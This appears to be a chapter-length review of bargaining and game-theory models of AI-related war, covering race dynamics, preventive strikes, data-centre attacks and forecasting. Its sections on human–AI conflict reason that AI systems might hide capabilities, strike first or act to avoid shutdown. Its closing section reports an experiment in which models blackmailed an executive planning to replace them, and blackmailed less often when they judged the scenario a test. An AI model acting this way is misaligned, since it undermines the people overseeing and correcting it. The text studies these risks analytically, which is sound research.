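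A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(W − L), and it costs c. Suppose W is 100, L is 40 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone brings a gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12 before the cost. One country's payoffs are then:

| | Both are cautious | It accelerates alone | Its rival accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 5 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 |
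| c = 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

When c is 5, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 65, although each would get 70 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so mutual caution is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 50 by accelerating too and 38 by being cautious. The countries then have a coordination problem, and each needs to be confident that the other will be cautious. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress sharing information and verifying commitments.

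The values here are made up for illustration. Abraham and colleagues leave the payoffs as symbols. They mention forecasts that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year, but they don't put these figures into the game. The conclusion depends on the values. If a catastrophe would lower payoffs by 1,000 on the table's scale, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when acceleration raises the probability of catastrophe by less than 1.2 percentage points, and in a coordination game when the increase is larger.

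The result also depends on the assumption that the second country to accelerate adds no further risk. Under this assumption, a country whose rival accelerates always does best to accelerate too, however terrible the catastrophe. Suppose instead that the second country added 15 to the loss of 20. Mutual acceleration would then be worth only 35, less than the 38 from staying cautious, and neither country would race. Abraham and colleagues say that future work could change this assumption, as well as the assumption that both countries see the risks and benefits in the same way.

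In a second version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 5, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and AI brings in the same money until then whatever the countries choose. If one country accelerates, the other does the same from the next round on. The first country's head start therefore lasts only one round. It is worth 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, which doesn't justify eventually losing 5. Both countries can therefore stay cautious, although the same numbers produced a race in the one-off game. They can do so only if each can quickly tell when the other has accelerated.

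Neither country can attack the other in this game. Instability between great powers is one of the dangers included in c, alongside misuse and uncontrolled AI. The model therefore helps explain why countries might race, but any war that follows is part of an assumed cost, not something the countries choose.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that each decide how much safety to give up to win the race. In this model, the danger can rise when teams know more about one another's progress, so transparency does not always make the race safer. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyzes several versions of the race and adds shared dangers that build up over time. He finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

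### War between people and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to war between people and AGI systems. He considers systems that have goals that conflict with ours, reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as we are. The two sides could in principle divide what they both want, such as energy and computing power, and avoid the losses from fighting. Goldstein argues that private information and commitment problems would make such a deal especially hard to reach.

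The first of his three reasons to expect information problems is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. If an AI system thinks it would win a conflict with probability 0.6 and people put its chance at 0.2, there is no deal that both prefer to fighting unless their combined losses from war would be at least 0.4 of the value at stake. The AI system could try to prove its strength by breaking into an important network, but its opponents would repair the weakness, much as Russia might have done if Japan had explained its plans in 1904. It might also prefer to look weak, if people would shut down a system that looked dangerous.

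Another reason is that AI systems are hard to interpret. Engineers can read every number inside a model without understanding its goals. Goldstein's third reason is that people and AI systems may analyse the same information differently, so they could disagree about who would win even if neither side had secrets.

People trying to understand an AI system have one advantage over a government trying to understand a rival. They can copy the system, put the copies in thousands of invented crises and watch what they do. This should reduce private information, unless the system can tell a test from a real crisis.

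The commitment problem comes from rapid jumps in AI capabilities. Suppose people would win a conflict with probability 0.9 today and 0.5 after the next jump, and fighting costs 0.2 in total. These numbers come from the original example of preventive war, in which the declining side attacks. Here people are the declining side, so the model predicts that they would start the war, perhaps by shutting the systems down. AI systems that expected this would have a reason to hide their progress or to strike first. A system that expected its developer to replace it soon would also be a declining power, so it too would have a reason to act early.

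Goldstein also worries that people and AI systems might lack shared focal points. A focal point, in Schelling's sense, is an option that people expect one another to choose because it stands out, such as a river as the place for armies to stop. Many limits on war are focal points. "No poison gas" is easier to keep to than "a little poison gas" because everyone can see where the line is. People and AI systems might not find the same lines obvious. If there were ten equally good places to stop and each side guessed independently, they would pick the same one only a tenth of the time. But current language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may find many of the same lines obvious as we do.

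Goldstein's remedies follow from these mechanisms. Better measurement would reduce disagreement about who would win, and a cap on improvements would prevent sudden jumps in power. AI systems designed to resemble people might be easier to coordinate with. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, which could give them a way to pursue their aims without fighting.

The assumption of comparable power is important. Suppose an AI system had a 98 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose 1 per cent of everything at stake by fighting. It would accept no less than 97 per cent, so people could avoid war only by living on the remaining 3 per cent or less. Bargaining would have prevented war, but few people would call the outcome safe. Rendall and colleagues worry about a case like this, in which superintelligence escapes human control and ends up at the top of the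 international order.

### Legal rights as a way to keep promises

The law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein propose a legal solution in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and AGI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to destroy or permanently disempower the other, whatever the other does. For example, each side might get 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Both sides therefore attack, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

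Salib and Goldstein think promising not to harm AI systems wouldn't help much. People give some animals a right not to suffer needless harm, but that right gives the animals nothing to offer in return. They would instead give AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI systems could then trade. Each deal would be small, so neither side would risk much by trusting the other once, and both would have a reason to behave well to keep trading.

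In the example, suppose trade would eventually be worth another 2 to each side, and war would end it. Peace is then worth 5, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Rights therefore turn this prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each side still needs some reason to expect peace. The RAND race model has a similar problem when a catastrophe would be very harmful.

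Salib and Goldstein draw their main evidence from relations between states, where they say economic interdependence tends to promote peace. That evidence is disputed, and Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The argument also depends on how much each side can gain from the other in future. An AI system that could soon do everything people do, at lower cost, might not value trade with them enough to forgo an attack that would succeed.

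A legal right is itself a promise, and people would control the courts and legislatures that enforced it. After a civil war, an outside power can sometimes guarantee a settlement, but a dispute between people and AI systems has no outside party. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would lose the benefits of trade if they took the AI systems' rights away. That would deter people as long as the trade is worth more to them than what they could gain by seizing the systems' property.

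Property could also make the commitment problem worse. An AI system that earns money can buy more computing power, which puts it in a stronger position to demand more. Fearon's result about small concessions suggests that a gradual shift needn't lead to war, but people might then give up most of what they have without any fighting.

### Would the AI side be a single actor?

Bargaining models treat each side as one decision-maker with settled aims. It isn't clear who or what that decision-maker would be for AI. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, give them different tasks and end them within minutes. If one copy makes a promise, the others may have no record of it, and a deal with one company's systems doesn't bind another's. Civil wars have a similar problem when a rebel group splits and one faction ignores the settlement. But copies might coordinate more easily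 than rebels, since they could predict one another's choices.

AI systems' aims may not be stable either. In the simulated crises, a restrained language model became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Developers also retrain their systems, and a retrained model may have different aims. Patell and Guest make the same point about governments, whose intentions can change after they make a promise, but an election doesn't usually change a country's aims as thoroughly as retraining could change a model's. If the aims change often enough, there may be no opponent that plans ahead. AI systems could still do great harm, but it would be more like an accident than a failed negotiation, and neither property rights nor better promises would prevent it.

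Goldstein could reply that governments aren't single actors either, and that bargaining models are still useful for studying them. Whether the comparison holds depends on which part of the argument it supports. People could misjudge a danger from AI systems whose capabilities are hard to measure, even if those systems weren't united. But a bargain requires someone on the AI side who can keep it.

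Humanity isn't a single actor either. A government that agreed to cap its AI systems would worry that a rival might not, and AI systems in conflict with one country could offer to help another. Researchers who study war between states mostly leave aside conflict with AI systems themselves. Mueller thinks that AI systems starting wars by themselves is unlikely and avoidable in the near term, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI as an independent threat. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, call any analysis that ignores the loss of control over AI "drastically incomplete".

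## Can arguments about AI and war meet the same standards?

The argument that AGI could cause a preventive war between states depends on five claims: AI will bring a large and fast shift in power; the threatened country will believe this while it still has time to act; an attack could stop or delay the shift; the leading country can't credibly promise restraint; and its threat of retaliation won't deter the attack. No country has gone to war over AGI, so researchers can't test the whole argument as Bell and Johnson tested the effect of expected power shifts. They can only look at the evidence for each claim separately.

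### How far ahead is the leader?

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to fourteen months. Other researchers can repeat this measurement, which makes it some of the best evidence in the argument. But it compares scores on standard tests, while the preventive-war model requires each side's chance of winning a war. Carroll and Kenkel could check CINC scores against the outcomes of past disputes, but nobody can do the same for a lead in AI, because no dispute between major powers has yet been decided by one.

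The same seven-month lead could also matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much AI speeds up research. If AI made research ten times faster in the leading country, seven months would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. Without that speedup, the follower would soon be where the leader is now.

The evidence about what AGI could do in a war comes mostly from earlier wars. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring real but limited military advantages. Competent enemies try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 depended on a deception, and French and British generals could have encircled its army if they had understood the plan sooner. AGI might find the best available plan, but that plan could still fail. Both sides in Ukraine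 responded to drones with jamming and nets, and Weisiger expects similar responses to AGI. An army that relied on AGI would lose machines constantly, so factory output would limit what it could do.

Some cases point the other way. Fearon mentions that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, though its opponent had no nuclear weapons. All these cases involve human planners, so we can learn from them what obstacles AGI would face but not how well it would deal with them. A more direct test would be to run the same military exercise many times, giving some staffs the best current AI models and others models from seven months earlier. This would at least show how much a seven-month lead helps today.

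### What do governments believe?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each. The first, which he gives about a 70 per cent chance, is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI). He expects China to watch American AI closely, and thinks it would have time to react if progress took months or years. But he notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies could also report exactly what an American laboratory had built without knowing how it would affect the balance of power.

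A rival could see US proposals and contracts for AI as preparation for a bid for dominance, but we don't know whether China's leaders do. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2024 proposal for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, made by a commission that advises the US Congress. Patell and Guest point out that the US government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

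Private assessments by those leaders would be much better evidence, but none is public. Surveys of AI researchers can't replace them, since researchers don't decide whether to attack. China's inaction so far is weak evidence too. Its leaders may not believe that AGI would let the United States dominate them, or they may believe it and fear retaliation. They may also be waiting until AGI seems imminent, as a rival does in Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes.

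Weisiger thinks preventive war is unlikely, but only if leaders share his view of AGI's limits.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) also links the attacks to US military use of such sites. In July Iran claimed a cruise missile attack on Amazon's facilities in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*.

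Russia struck data centres in Ukraine in September. Its defence ministry said the centres handled military intelligence, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News' *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Armenian-language article *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (mitk.am, 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that they could strike data centres too. The article says the strikes were also meant to disrupt military planning and communications.

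No report gives a preventive motive for any of these attacks, and the attackers explained them by the needs of wars already under way. The choice of targets fits that explanation, though governments sometimes lie about their reasons. The Yandex strikes come closest to an attack on AI, because the sites housed three supercomputers with American chips that Russia can't easily replace. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites an estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, so Ukraine had little reason to attack the sites to keep Russia from building AGI.

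Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a huge planned AI campus. In October, Iran's security chief warned that Gulf data centres would be targets if the fighting resumed, but he did not tie the threat to progress in AI. The UAE is reportedly reviewing the project, so an attacker can slow the construction of AI infrastructure without intending to.

These attacks do provide evidence about whether force could stop an AI project. Amazon's region in the UAE has three sites and can survive the loss of one, but Iran disabled two. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in mid-September that Amazon data centres there and in Bahrain were still offline. Amazon said it couldn't restore data held only at two of the facilities, though most customers had recovered by using backups or moving to other regions. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше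 залежить від дата-центрів* reports that when a Russian attack destroyed a company's data centre in Kyiv, only about one in twenty of its customers were affected, because the company had reserved capacity in three other countries.

An AI company could likewise keep copies of its models abroad, but it would find it much harder to keep a spare set of the many thousands of chips it uses to train new ones. Delaney notes that this computing power is very concentrated today, but that the United States could move training underground or spread it over many sites. The argument is missing an estimate of how many months a given attack would delay progress. Even after the 2025 strikes on Iran, where the targets were well known, American estimates of the delay they caused varied widely.

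### Promises and threats

The argument that no promise of restraint would be believable rests mostly on theory, or on evidence from other kinds of conflict. The students in Quek's experiment attacked much less often when the other side's demand was binding, and Walter found that civil wars were easier to settle with an outside guarantor. No outsider could enforce a promise made by a country powerful enough to dominate everyone. Threatened governments can also point to Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and had Crimea seized by Russia twenty years later.

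Patell and Guest find some precedent for restraint in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. Delaney considers a rule that would forbid American AI models to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a new AI without the same rule. He suspects that the United States wouldn't accept such strict limits on itself.

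But the promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up only needs to trust it until then. Researchers could randomly assign officials from several countries to read different versions of a pledge, then ask how likely American domination would be if that pledge were made. This would be more evidence than anyone has now, although we couldn't use the answers to determine what a government would do in a crisis.

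The main evidence on whether the threat of retaliation deters attacks is that nuclear powers have avoided major direct wars with each other since 1945. That record is long, but it includes only a few pairs of rivals and is much weaker evidence about sabotage than about open war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a defender usually deters attacks by making them expensive or likely to fail. If an attack costs almost nothing, a government may try it even when success is very unlikely.

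The argument may therefore be right about sabotage but wrong about war. To find out, researchers would need to know how often governments identify who sabotaged them and how often they then retaliate with force.

### Putting numbers into the condition

In the model of preventive war, the threatened country attacks if pH + T(pH − pL) − (cA + cB) is greater than 1. Suppose it has an even chance of winning a war today, so pH is 0.5. Its chance later (pL), the number of later periods (T) and the total costs of war then determine the result:

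| Chance of winning later | Later periods | Total costs of war | Left side of the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.5 | War |

All five rows are compatible with the available evidence. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 corresponds to a 60 per cent chance that the leader becomes able to take everything. The third row corresponds to a 40 per cent chance, and we have no measurement that would show which figure is more accurate. The number of later periods is just as uncertain. It would be small if China expected to catch up quickly and very large if the first country to build AGI could keep its lead for good.

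The result also depends on what an attack achieves. Suppose the two sides divide each period's prize according to their power. If the shift in the second row lasts three periods, preventing it saves the threatened country 0.9, while delaying it by one period saves only 0.3. Sabotage that costs 0.4 is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents the shift. A cyberattack that costs 0.01 is worth trying even with a 5 per cent chance of preventing the shift, because it saves 0.045 on average. But it isn't worth trying if there is also a 10 per cent chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates, doing damage worth 1.

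Delaney gives the first premise a 70 per cent chance. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, by cyberattacks or other means, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. He multiplies the three to estimate a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM slows AI development in this way. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down.

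Lowering each of his three estimates by 20 percentage points reduces the 25 per cent to 8 per cent, and raising each by 20 points increases it to 58 per cent. His estimates are useful because they show where he disagrees with other people, but the conclusion is no more certain than the guesses behind it.

### Forecasting what has never happened

The largest of these gaps is what AGI, which doesn't exist yet, could do in a war. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares the discussion to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they play. If one person proposes a defence, such as disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, another can always imagine an AGI that gets round it, perhaps by brainwashing the people who run the systems.

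Fearon argues that a meaningful discussion of policy becomes very hard if we can assume any ability that the laws of physics allow. There would be endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI research everywhere at once. Racing to build AGI first wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power.

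Fearon prefers to start with what AGI couldn't do. It couldn't predict which way an army will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It couldn't predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because that depends on too many events that nobody can observe. It might offer a probability, but we would have no similar events to check it against, so we couldn't tell a better forecast from a misleading one.

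This difficulty also applies to Fearon's own forecast that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI. He can reply that the difficulty supports his forecast, because a leader who can't test a plan for a disarming first strike will be reluctant to try it. That is a good reason to expect caution, but leaders sometimes act on untested plans, as Russia's leaders did when they invaded Ukraine with a plan to complete the invasion in ten days.

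Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general complaint in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). A forecaster can get a probability from past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path. Without either, the forecaster has to rely on judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median experienced forecaster at 0.38 per cent. The two groups discussed the question at length, but their estimates hardly converged.

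Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance of war over AGI and another gives 10 per cent. If there is no war, the result favours the first forecaster by only 1.1 to one, because the two gave peace a 99 and a 90 per cent chance. It would take 25 independent cases, all of them peaceful, to favour the first forecaster by ten to one, and the first arrival of AGI will probably provide only one case.

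Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the opposite mistake, setting a very high standard of evidence, leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence partly to delay regulation. The paper calls for the first AI rules to help governments find and study risks, and lists fifteen ways to do this.

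*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, similarly proposes that policy should help to produce evidence as well as respond to it, for instance by encouraging testing before models are released, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. Narayanan co-wrote the paper, so someone can distrust probabilities of catastrophe and still want governments to act before the evidence is complete.

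How much evidence a policy needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a war over AGI would do 100 units of harm, and a measure would halve the chance of one. If the measure is a reporting rule that does 0.1 units of harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of war is above 0.2 per cent. If it does 20 units of harm, the chance has to be above 40 per cent. The forecasters who said 1 and 10 per cent should therefore both accept the reporting rule and reject the more harmful measure. Casper and his co-authors make a good case for measures that do little harm and can be reversed, but the same reasoning does not support bombing a data centre based on a guess.

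We would learn more about AI's abilities from reporting rules and tests, but very little about what foreign leaders believe. Some results could also frighten a rival, so a government would have to decide which ones to publish.

### The view from 1945

In 1945 nobody had seen a rivalry between nuclear powers. People made forecasts about the bomb anyway, and we can check some of them.

The most successful forecasts were based on theory. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worked out that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), Bernard Brodie reasoned from a few properties of the bomb, such as its ability to destroy a city and the lack of any adequate defence, that the main purpose of armed forces would be to avert wars rather than win them. His method was similar to Fearon's, and his conclusion has held up fairly well. But forecasters can also misjudge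 what is possible. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine".

Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, wrote in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the bomb, thought it might take the Soviet Union as long as twenty. The Soviet Union got the bomb four years after Hiroshima. Forecasts of nuclear war did worse. In 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. That did not happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right to distrust his forecast.

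Waiting for better forecasts would still have been a mistake. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss international control of the bomb with the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. They refused. Nobody knows whether this would have worked, but an offer made before the bomb existed would have required giving up less, and would have been more believable, than one made afterwards. This supports Casper and his co-authors. But threatening the Soviet Union with war to preserve the American monopoly would also have been early action without conclusive evidence, and it could have done far more harm.

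The best support for Bommasani and colleagues comes from the search for Soviet nuclear tests. In 1947, the United States began organising a system to detect foreign nuclear explosions, when many officials expected none for years. In September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test. The system was useful whichever forecast of that test's timing turned out to be right.

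Because we know that nuclear war didn't happen in those years, we can easily draw lessons that are too simple. If the chance of war was 30 per cent, peace was still the most likely outcome. People who had argued for drastic action would look foolish today because there was no war, which would be a bad reason to dismiss them.

### Do findings about states apply to AI systems?

The mathematics of the bargaining models applies to anything that meets their assumptions. An AI system that has stable goals, plans ahead and expects its position to get worse would have the same reason to attack early as a declining state. But Weisiger's estimates of how long wars last and the estimates of countries' audience costs come from data on governments with armies, borders and voters. None of the datasets include AI systems, so researchers can't use these findings to estimate the risk of war between people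 and AI systems. They can, however, test AI agents to check whether the bargaining models' assumptions hold.

One experiment bears on Goldstein's worry that a system about to be replaced would act early. Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), gave sixteen AI models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him more than 90 per cent of the time. But the researchers' scenario left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so the result is a poor guide to how often models would resort to blackmail elsewhere.

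Their results also show that such tests are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it described the situation as a test. Newer models may behave differently in either case.

Researchers could run several more specific tests with the agents available now:

| Prediction | Test | Result that would count against it |
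|---|---|---|
| Agents with low private costs of fighting fight at least as often as agents with high ones. | Assign hidden costs at random and repeat the test under several bargaining procedures. | High-cost agents fight more often. |
| Agents attack when the coming loss of power exceeds what peace saves. | Change the size of the loss and keep everything else the same. | Attacks are equally common above and below the threshold. |
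| A longer future makes a declining agent more likely to attack. | Repeat Tingley's game with AI agents. | Attacks stay the same or become rarer. |
| People and AI systems see different stopping points as obvious. | Ask both to choose a limit on a conflict without communicating. | They match each other as often as people match people. |
| A deal with one copy of a system doesn't bind the others. | Give a new copy the record of a deal and a chance to profit by breaking it. | New copies keep the deal as reliably as the copy that made it. |

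The first test is especially useful because it uses Fey and Ramsay's prediction, which holds for every bargaining procedure if the odds of winning are public and the two sides' costs are unrelated. If the prediction failed, the agents would have to be misunderstanding the game or not pursuing the payoffs they were given, and either way the bargaining model would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

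Each test should also describe the same payoffs in several ways, for example as a war, a business dispute and an abstract game. If an agent's choices depend mostly on the description, we can't infer its goals from its choices under any single description. Agents' training data may also include accounts of the experiments they are repeating, so researchers would need to change the numbers and disguise the setting.

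A result for one model may not hold for its successor. Researchers could test this too, by predicting each new model's behaviour from the results for earlier ones and then giving it the same tests. If the predictions kept failing, there would be little reason to treat today's agents as evidence about AGI.
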